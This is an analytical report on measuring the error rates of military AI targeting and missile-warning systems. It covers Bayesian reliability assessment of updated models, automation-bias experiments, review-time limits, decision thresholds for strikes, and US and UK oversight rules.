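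The 300 error-free trials of version 2 may restore some of the lost confidence. How much they restore depends on how high version 2's error rate would be if it exceeded the bound. The table cautiously assumes that a version that meets the bound has an error rate of exactly 0.1%.

| Error rate if version 2 misses the bound | Chance of 300 clean trials at that rate | Confidence in 0.1% afterwards |
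|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.1% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 99% |

Three hundred trials are enough to reveal an update that made the system much worse, but they can barely distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. To claim the tighter bound with 95% confidence, the developers would have to argue that updates either do no harm or do a lot of harm. That seems unlikely for retraining, which can easily make a model slightly worse.

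### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini, Zhao, Bishop and colleagues have developed this kind of reasoning into a method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. An assessor makes only a few statements that the evidence supports, such as "90% sure that the new version is no worse", rather than giving a probability for every possible error rate, as ordinary Bayesian inference requires. The calculation then finds the worst conclusion that any prior consistent with those statements would allow.

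Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, derived the worst-case average error rate of a new version before anyone has tested it. If *p* is the old version's bound, α the doubt about that bound, and *c* the confidence that the new version is no worse, with *c* larger than α, then

worst-case average = 1 − (*c* − α)(1 − *p*)

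In the example this is 1 − (0.9 − 0.05)(1 − 0.001), or about 15%, because the worst prior gives a 15% chance that version 2 fails every time. After 300 clean trials the method gives 0.12%. The average falls quickly because a version that often fails would almost never pass 300 trials. But no number of clean trials can bring it below 0.1% unless the assessor adds another statement, such as some probability that version 1 never fails. Such a statement might be defensible for a simple reactor shutdown system, but it is not credible for software that recognises tanks.

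Littlewood and colleagues showed that using the old version's estimate as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certain to be no worse. Suppose version 1's error rate is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. If we use this as the prior for version 2, the average error rate after 300 clean trials is 0.16%. But if the update would have cut a 1% rate to 0.4% and left a 0.1% rate unchanged, the correct average is 0.19%. A version with a 0.4% error rate is much more likely to pass 300 trials than one with a 1% rate, so the clean run is weaker evidence that version 2 has the 0.1% rate.

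*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes a scenario in which failure-free operation of the old system raised confidence in the new one up to about 500 million trials, then began to lower it. The assessor had said only that the new system was probably no worse overall. The cases in which it was worse might all be ones where the old system was exceptionally good, and half a billion trials without a failure suggest that the old system was that good.

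Their remedy is a stronger assumption, *unconditional improvement*: the new system is no worse than the old one with, say, 90% probability, however good the old one was. With unlimited clean experience of version 1 and a design target of 0.01%, their formula gives 90% confidence, before any new trials, that version 2 meets the 0.1% bound. Three hundred clean trials raise this to 92%, and about 830 raise it to 95%.

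The assumption suits a change such as adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system, since the new system can then fail only where the old one did. But retraining changes values throughout a model, so version 2 may fail on images that version 1 got right. A filter that could only withdraw an unchanged model's alerts would satisfy the assumption for false alarms, but misses would become more common if the filter withdrew any correct alerts.

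The newest work leaves this problem open. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to the chance that software will run without failure in future. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume the software stays fixed and leave updates to later research. For a retrained model, the hardest input to justify is still the 90% confidence that retraining has not made it worse. Developers could count how often earlier retrainings made the model worse, but if two out of 20 did, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 32%.

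### Reliability growth

Reliability growth models estimate how fast a system improves as engineers test it and fix its faults. The US Defense Department uses them in planning tests, among other things, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). In the version described in NIST's *NHPP power law*, the expected number of failures by time *t*, and the failure rate at that time, are

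*M*(*t*) = *a* × *t*^*b*

*m*(*t*) = *a* × *b* × *t*^(*b* − 1)

If *b* is 1, the rate is constant, and if *b* is between 0 and 1, failures become rarer. The growth slope, 1 − *b*, is typically 0.3 to 0.6 in industry, according to NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a system fails ten times in its first 100 hours and ten more times by hour 400. Its failure rate halves between hours 100 and 400, from 5 to 2.5 per 100 hours, and each further halving takes four times as much total testing.

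The formula closely fits Littlewood and Strigini's data on a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, which implies a *b* of about 0.47. With that value, the time between failures should have grown by a factor of about 3.7, and Littlewood and Strigini estimated 3.6.

That success depends on repairs that remove one fault without changing the rest of the program. Retraining can remove a hundred errors and introduce eighty, so the error rate may jump up or down with each version. A smooth curve fitted to five versions would average out those jumps and predict an improvement in the sixth that might not happen. The curve also applies to only one environment. Steady improvement on video from Afghanistan would have been a poor predictor of performance in the Philippines, where the same models did much worse.

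### Regression tests and monitoring

A *regression test* runs the old and new versions on the same stored inputs to find out what got worse. Suppose version 1 misclassifies 200 of 10,000 images and version 2 misclassifies 180. An image-by-image comparison might show that version 2 corrected 120 errors and made 100 new ones. If each of these 220 changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, a gap of 20 or more in either direction would occur about one time in five. Operators who had learned which images version 1 misclassifies would also face 100 unfamiliar errors.

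Stored images cover only conditions that someone has already encountered, so developers also need to monitor the system after release. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe what to log for each decision of a car's safety monitor: the software version, the input, the driving conditions and, later, the correct answer. In their hypothetical example, 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions include two false alarms and two misses. A coarser log might record only that there were four failures. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

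A military log would also need to record the alert threshold and filter settings, since a change in settings alone altered what NORAD's radars reported in 2023. It may be hard to find out whether the system was right. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it had to brake. Similarly, inspecting a burnt-out truck may not reveal whether it was a missile launcher.

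Even with good labels, staff may not notice for some time that an update has made the system worse. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%, and staff check 500 randomly chosen decisions and raise the alarm if they find at least ten errors. They will detect the change only 54% of the time. If they check 1,000 decisions and raise the alarm at 16 errors, they will detect it 84% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the error rate has stayed at 1%.

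Old data can also hide the change. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a formula for updating a test result with field data. If a safeguard worked in *s* of *t* earlier trials and in *y* of *n* cases in use, its estimated success rate is (*s* + *y*)/(*t* + *n*). Suppose it worked in 2,970 of 3,000 trials but, after an update, in only 180 of 200 cases. The combined estimate is 98.4%, although the updated safeguard worked in only 90% of cases. Giving the earlier trials less weight would reveal the problem sooner.

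Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, point out that for the strictest requirements, successful operation before deployment can never provide enough assurance. One response, which they call "confidence bootstrapping", is for developers to limit a system's use at first and expand it as it builds up a record of operating without failures. For targeting software, this works only if somebody finds out promptly which strikes hit the wrong object.

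### The check added to Maven after Minab

After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir reportedly added a check to Maven for outdated or inconsistent target records. How much the check helps depends on which data it compares. A check of only the official database would have missed the analyst's 2019 remark about the building, which was in a separate tool, but a comparison of old and new satellite images might have caught the change.

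If no other case like Minab became known, that would be weak evidence that the check works. US forces had hit about 7,800 targets by late March. If the rate of known misidentifications had been one in 7,800, there would be a 37% chance of none in the next 7,800 targets even with no improvement. Rejecting the old rate with 95% confidence would require about 23,400 targets without a known error, and the count would still omit undiscovered errors.

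A before-and-after comparison would have the same weaknesses as Shabibi's for Somalia, because the pace of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed since February.

The Pentagon could get a better answer from its own records. Staff could assemble 1,000 target entries, including 50 they know are out of date, and run them through Maven with and without the check. They would count how many of the 50 outdated entries Maven flags in each run, and how many of the 950 sound entries it flags by mistake. The set should include the Minab entry, but the score should not, since Palantir presumably built the check with that case in mind.

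That would measure the check but not its effect on the target list, because a flag prevents an error only if someone acts on it. To measure the effect, staff could apply the check to a random half of new entries and have a separate team audit both halves against fresh images. If the check cut the share of wrong entries from 2% to 1%, auditors would need about 2,300 entries in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Maven can reportedly process more than twice that many targets in a day, although auditing each one carefully would take much longer.

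## How often do human operators catch a misread signal?

Experiments have produced very different estimates. West Point cadets switched to a wrong aircraft identification in about 8% of the cases where an AI recommended one. In a simulated drone war, people changed their answer about two-thirds of the time when a robot randomly disagreed with them. Nobody has published a figure for people who review real targets.

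The figure matters because a wrong alert usually does harm only if people act on it:

rate of harmful errors = (rate of wrong alerts) × (chance that people fail to stop one)

In the earlier example, a system raised 1,000 false alarms in a year and staff approved strikes on 20 of them, so they failed to stop 2%. That rate can change whenever the software does, so it isn't a fixed property of the staff.

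### Why better software may not mean fewer wrong strikes

Suppose an upgrade cuts the false alarms from 1,000 to 100. If staff still let 2% of them through, wrong strikes fall from 20 to two. But almost half of all alerts are now correct, up from one in twelve, so staff may check them less carefully. If they let 20% of the false alarms through, there are 20 wrong strikes, as many as before the upgrade.

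The share of wrong alerts that reviewers pass can rise even if the staff are just as careful. Suppose that 80 of 100 wrong alerts are obvious mistakes and 20 are hard to recognise. If reviewers pass 1% of the obvious ones and half of the hard ones, about 11 get through. If an update then removes all 80 obvious mistakes, ten of the remaining 20 still get through. The software makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get past reviewers falls by only about 7%.

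It is risky to multiply an error rate from a software test by a human error rate from a separate experiment, because operators have to review the mistakes that this particular software makes.

### Following wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify ten aircraft each as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

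Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But a switch is not necessarily an error, since the advice could be right. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly had "extensive testing and training".

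Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the original sample. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9%, but these percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, they estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

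Even 8.3% is too low an estimate of the AI errors cadets would miss, because it leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and did not need to switch. Cadets misidentified 23% of aircraft in the practice rounds. If they did equally well in the real rounds, they would have left about 31% of the AI's wrong identifications uncorrected. The same calculation gives about 66% for the public, who were wrong 48% of the time in the practice rounds.

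Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than overtrust. That figure is doubtful because the count seems to include trials in which the advice matched the answer a cadet had already given, leaving nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of those rounds, there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice in total, which is close to the paper's count of 516.

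Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, although its advice was no better. This result is relevant to whether the two factors are independent, because a good reputation alone made the cadets easier to mislead.

People deferred far more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave a random opinion, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

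| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military procedures. Participants could not look at the symbol again and never learned who had been right. On average, they were only about 55% confident in their first answers.

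An Australian experiment had the opposite result. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed each of 81 trainee officers 12 video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had them decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated image-recognition software, some of them wrong. Neither correct nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference, although with 81 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

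The trainees may have ignored the labels because they could see for themselves whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera. Dobos and colleagues had also warned them that labels might be wrong, but that is a less likely explanation, because Holbrook's robot also told people it was fallible and they followed it anyway. If the trainees did rely on what they could see, an analyst who checks a target against an old database entry is more like Holbrook's participants, because the evidence needed to contradict the machine is not on the screen.

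The largest military experiment found that participants distrusted the AI system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was largest when many civilians were at risk and disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

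This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because someone who approves fewer strikes may be rejecting right and wrong targets alike. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are studying them.

### When the machine is usually right

Accurate software rarely makes mistakes, so a person reviewing its output is looking for something rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied the equivalent problem in visual searches, such as looking for knives in luggage. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

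If reviewers missed software errors at the same rates, 10,000 proposed targets would give these results:

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals | Share missed by reviewers | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The software has become 50 times better, but the combined result is only about 12 times better. Someone who assumed that reviewers would still miss 7% of the errors would expect seven wrong approvals, not 30. The comparison is loose, because spotting a knife is a different task from noticing that a building is no longer a barracks.

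Even experienced observers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in the normal workload than when they later reviewed all 100 cases in one session.

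Some kinds of target can be even rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer may see mislabelled trucks every day but a school on a former naval base only once in a career.

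*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people monitoring an automated system detected more of its failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. This fits the evidence from Ukraine, where staff discarded nearly all of Maven's wrong detections when there were a great many of them.

Researchers have had little success in reducing misses of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only short bursts of trials with many targets and feedback on people's answers helped, and they also led to more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most such misses to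 wandering attention, which would help to explain why adding a second searcher does little to reduce them.

### When the machine is usually wrong

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a true alert. These false alarms result from a low alert threshold, which Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) describe as normal in software that looks for underwater mines, in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that many false alarms may lead people to trust the system less, respond more slowly and respond to fewer alarms. Psychologists call this the *cry wolf* effect.

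Because of this effect, a more sensitive system can lead people to act on fewer threats. In the earlier example, a lower threshold raised detections from 90 to 99 out of 100 threats but added more than 19,000 false alarms. Suppose officers acted on 90% of true alerts before the change, or 81 threats. If the extra false alarms reduced that share to 70%, they would act on about 69. The lower threshold leads to more missed threats if officers act on fewer than about 82% of true alerts.

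The strength of the effect in practice is uncertain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reviews studies of warnings in cars. Several found that drivers complied less when false alarms were common, but others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. A driver can usually look up and see whether there is a hazard, which an officer with a missile warning can't do.

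### Three minutes per target

Twenty reviewers on a 12-hour shift would have just under three minutes for each of 5,000 proposed targets. If two people had to check each target separately, each person would have about 1.4 minutes per target.

If a thorough check, with fresh images and other records, takes 30 minutes, the team could do at most 480 in a day, with no time left for the other 4,520 targets. If reviewers thoroughly checked only 250 suspicious targets, they would have an average of 87 seconds for each of the rest. They would also have to decide which 250 were suspicious after a similarly brief look.

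The next table assumes that 2% of proposals are wrong. The shares missed are made up.

| Targets per day | Time for each | Wrong proposals | Share missed | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29 minutes | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 100 | 40% | 40 |

In the last row, wrong approvals rise 40-fold, because the list is ten times as long and the shorter review makes people miss four times the share of errors. Shereshevsky, whose own experiment found no automation bias, considers the scale and speed of target production the more serious risk. He mainly worries that armies will destroy more even when every target is lawful.

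No published experiment shows how many errors people miss when given three minutes rather than 29. The closest evidence uses much shorter times. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people on whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again.

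The system's help improved accuracy most when people had the least time. But when the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three speeds, even when they had ten seconds. On average, people with the system's help were less accurate than the system alone. They failed to correct some of its errors and overruled it in some cases where it was right.

The evidence on time pressure is modest. The system made only two errors at each speed, and an earlier version of the experiment with easier photographs showed the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant. In the harder rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people switched to follow AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, but those rounds had both less time and more obscured pictures.

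Whether three minutes is enough to review a target depends on the kind of error. A reviewer might notice within seconds that a bus has been labelled as a missile launcher, but could spend the full three minutes on an outdated record without finding any sign of a problem. Reviews for Lavender were reported to take 20 seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect.

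### Does a human in the loop make the machine's error rate unimportant?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Readers might naturally conclude that the machine's errors therefore matter little, though Cooper did not say so.

The nuclear record is the best evidence for that conclusion. Officers ended all six US threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983 without a launch, and neither the Soviet alarm of 1983 nor the Norwegian rocket of 1995 led to one. But by the method used earlier for zero counts, eight cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% per serious alarm, even if they were independent.

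Those officers also had advantages that a targeting cell lacks. Serious alarms came less than once a year on average, several command posts worked on each one, and satellites and radars provided separate evidence. The officers had strong reason to doubt an alarm because a surprise nuclear attack was very unlikely on any given day, whereas a wartime reviewer with thousands of proposed targets expects most of them to be real.

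People did worse at catching errors when they lacked independent evidence. Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications in 2003, reviewers left the school in Minab on the target list for years, and the first readers missed the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship.

Reviewers also can't correct errors they never see. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows a choice has been made. The simplest case is a missed threat. In the earlier example, the staff never saw the ten threats that the system failed to report, so even the most careful review couldn't have caught them.

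If 100 of 5,000 daily proposals are wrong, reviewers have to catch 99 of those 100 to limit wrong approvals to one a day. If they failed as often as the West Point cadets switched to wrong advice, they would approve about eight wrong proposals a day, and if they failed at the cadets' estimated overall rate of 31%, they would approve 31. Halving the software's errors would halve the wrong approvals if reviewers kept missing the same share, but if they became twice as likely to miss an error, the number of wrong approvals would stay the same.

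An armed force could measure its reviewers' failure rate by copying the mammogram study. Staff would plant target entries they know are wrong in the normal queue. If reviewers approved any of these, staff would remove them before they reached a strike list. Ten planted entries a day among 5,000 would add little to the workload. They would also barely change how common errors are, so reviewers would be unlikely to become more alert from meeting more of them. If reviewers approved 90 of the 300 entries planted over 30 days, their failure rate for errors of that kind would be about 30%, give or take five percentage points.

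## How do error estimates affect decisions on oversight and deployment?

The main US and British rules on military AI require testing but set no maximum error rate. Officials decide case by case how many errors to accept, and the public rarely learns what estimate they used. Error estimates should matter a great deal in these decisions, because an alert that is reliable enough to send people to a shelter can still be far too unreliable to justify firing a weapon.

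### When to act on an alert

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of ignoring a real threat. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and ignoring the alert costs *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

Suppose an alert warns of a missile heading for a base. Sheltering during a false alarm loses an hour of work and risks a few injuries, which together someone might count as equivalent to 0.01 deaths. Staying in the open during a real attack kills five people. People should take shelter if the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real.

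Suppose an alert identifies a vehicle as a missile launcher. A strike would kill 20 people if the vehicle is a bus, while leaving a real launcher alone would lead to two deaths on average. A strike therefore reduces expected deaths only if the alert has more than a 91% chance of being right.

The same rule gives the highest false-positive rate *f* that a system can have if people are to act on its alerts without further checks. With detection rate *d* and base rate *b*,

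*f* < *d* × (*M* / *C*) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

The table applies this to the example system from the start, which detects 90 of 100 real threats among a million harmless observations.

| Action | *C* | *M* | Probability needed | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take shelter | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Strike | 20 | 2 | 91% | 0.0009% |

That system has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a precision of 8%, which is easily good enough for the shelter alarm. For strikes, it would have to raise fewer than one-hundredth as many false alarms. In a war with 100 times as many threats, its precision would rise to 90%, still just short of what a strike requires.

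Statistics cannot supply *C* and *M*. With the same software and error rate, a commander who gave the lives of people on the bus a tenth as much weight would need only a 50% chance that the vehicle was a launcher.

*M* also depends on what else a commander could do. For a nuclear launch, *M* is only what a country would lose by waiting. If its submarines could survive an attack and retaliate later, that loss may be small compared with starting a nuclear war by mistake. Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that some Russian analysts prefer launching on warning because their forces might not survive a first strike. In the rule's terms, they think *M* is large, so they accept weaker evidence. The alternative he describes, launch under attack, requires evidence from more independent sensors, which reduces false indications but takes more time.

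A better error estimate is also more useful for some decisions than for others. If the shelter alarm's precision is somewhere between 2% and 20%, people should take shelter regardless, so more testing would not change the decision. More testing might change the decision on a strike recommendation whose precision is somewhere between 85% and 95%, because that range includes the 91% threshold.

### Fast warning and unambiguous warning

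US Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning comes close to applying this rule. It allows more false reports in regional ("assured") warning than in strategic warning, for the sake of speed. A false regional alarm mostly means that troops lose some time under cover, while strategic warning must be "unambiguous" because it could lead to a nuclear launch.

Hayes describes how this preference affects a warning crew. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a regional missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may cut this to one. The second action protects more against a slip of the hand than against a misreading, because the same operator takes both actions.

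A unit that releases a false report must immediately send a cancellation and call the users. If a system fault keeps producing false reports, the unit can stop transmitting until someone fixes it, at the risk of missing a real launch.

The instruction treats the rate of "anomalous" reports as adjustable. Each of the system's three jobs (detecting an event, judging whether it is a threat and notifying the command centres) has its own trade-off between performance and anomalous reports. The released text does not give the settings or the resulting rates. Staff evaluate regional warning with ten measures of effectiveness, but all ten are redacted. Hayes infers that they include how long a report takes to arrive and how much warning time remains before impact. If he is right, the measures may track speed more than false reports.

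He also criticizes how often the instruction demands "unambiguous" information, since real information is usually degraded. The decision rule supports his objection, because no sensor can deliver a probability of 100%. A numerical requirement, such as no more than one false strategic report in a given number of years, would be easier to test.

Regional and strategic warning share equipment, so Hayes also fears that a regional event could reach the central system within seconds and grow into a larger alarm there. A false-report rate that is acceptable to troops in the Gulf might then become a problem for officers in Colorado. The instruction may no longer be in force, and no current public figures like NORAD's yearly counts show how often this happens.

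### When a human check is worth the delay

Error estimates also affect whether a person should approve each strike. Suppose a system proposes strikes on launchers, 2% of its proposed targets are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of those errors, and a wrong strike kills 20 people. Review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.24 lives per proposal. If each launcher that escapes leads to two deaths, review saves more lives than it loses as long as the delay lets fewer than about 12% of the launchers escape.

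If only 0.2% of proposals were wrong, review would save a tenth as many lives, and it would be worthwhile only if the delay let fewer than about 1.2% escape. A commander who believed the lower figure when the higher one was true might remove a check that was saving lives. The calculation also depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of errors. Reviewers who consult the same outdated record as the software may catch almost none, and would then need better evidence more than extra time.

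US doctrine may be moving towards fewer checks. An unpublished revision of the targeting manual, approved in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. At present a person has to initiate each action, but under the new arrangement a proposal that nobody has looked at could become a strike. The revision also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

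### Rules without a number

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. According to the department's summary, a weapon must have shown "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". One official could take "appropriate" to mean fewer than one wrong engagement in 100, and another fewer than one in 10,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating the first standard takes 300 error-free trials, and demonstrating the second takes 30,000.

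According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, operators must have an interface they can readily understand and training that explains the system's limitations in realistic conditions. Error rates would be an obvious part of that training.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, so those officials in effect accept the risk. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports. The review may rarely have happened. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a Pentagon official asked in 2023 would not comment on individual systems. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.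 The report must include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, but it does not have to include an error estimate.

The directive calls for new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. This should cover retraining, but it is less suited to changes outside the system, such as new enemy camouflage or outdated target records, which can raise the error rate even if the software stays the same.

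Another limitation is that the directive governs only weapon systems, so software that just recommends targets, as Maven does, generally falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software leading to a strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, Maven might need the same kind of testing and approval as an autonomous missile.

The Pentagon's December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems covers how to test them. Each programme's own requirements set the pass mark, and the official who approves the programme decides whether a shortfall is acceptable. Under Pentagon guidance, testing continues after fielding, as models and conditions change.

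Britain's defence AI policy, JSP 936, dates from late 2024 and leaves the acceptable error rate to the people responsible for each project. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and the riskiest projects go to higher officials or ministers. Teams are supposed to reassess a system when it or its use changes.

A single error limit for every system would be too strict for a shelter alarm or too lax for a strike, as the decision rule shows, so there is reason not to set one. But the rules could require each programme to state its own limit, with the denominator and test conditions, before testing begins. Otherwise officials can decide what counts as "appropriate" after seeing the results.

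The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated version appears to be public as of early December. The memorandum also asked for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but again gives no acceptable failure rate. It also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so its effect on oversight depends largely on which tests the new directive treats as unnecessary.

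### Fewer people to measure errors

Even a numerical limit would achieve little without staff to check it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run their own tests, but DOT&E judges those tests independently and reports to Congress. It now has about half the staff to do this, while the number of AI projects is growing.

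The rules that the remaining testers follow also lack detail in places. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO found that department-wide policies on systems engineering and testing do not describe specific processes for applying leading practices.

Someone has to keep counting errors after deployment. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) counts 378 AI uses reported within the department. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including some for automatic target recognition. Six had identified risks of using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so not knowing may be reasonable. Ten projects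 are too few to estimate the share of all 378 that lack monitoring.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. These figures measure effort rather than accuracy, but an understaffed office would have trouble showing that the software it oversees is accurate, even if it is.

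### What Congress has asked for

A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with six questions about the coming revision of the directive. He asked how it would prevent friendly fire, including incidents resulting from AI targeting recommendations, and whether staff working on civilian harm would help develop and test the weapons.

Gallego also raised a risk that a test score would not include. If a US weapon killed a host country's civilians, that country might withdraw the use of its bases or airspace. This gives an adversary a reason to deceive a hastily fielded system into killing those civilians. Losing a base would increase *C* in the decision rule, and the adversary's deception would make the actual error rate higher than the rate measured in ordinary tests.

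The Pentagon could answer all six questions fully by describing its procedures, without giving an error rate. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Figures on how many proposals were wrong, and how many of those the reviewers stopped, would make questions about control easier to settle.

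Congress may press harder for information after Democrats take over the defence committees on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Jack Reed, who criticised the cuts at the test office, as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. A committee could ask how many targets Maven proposed in Iran, how many of them reviewers rejected and why, and how many later proved wrong, with the figures broken down by software version.

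### Should armed forces publish their error rates?

Human Rights Watch argues that openness about weapons reviews builds trust, makes monitoring easier and promotes accountability. Publishing error rates with definitions would also let outsiders find mistakes in the measurements and determine what Maven's 60% refers to. Allies who fly in the same airspace, as the British Tornado crew did in 2003, have a more direct interest in these rates because errors could endanger their crews.

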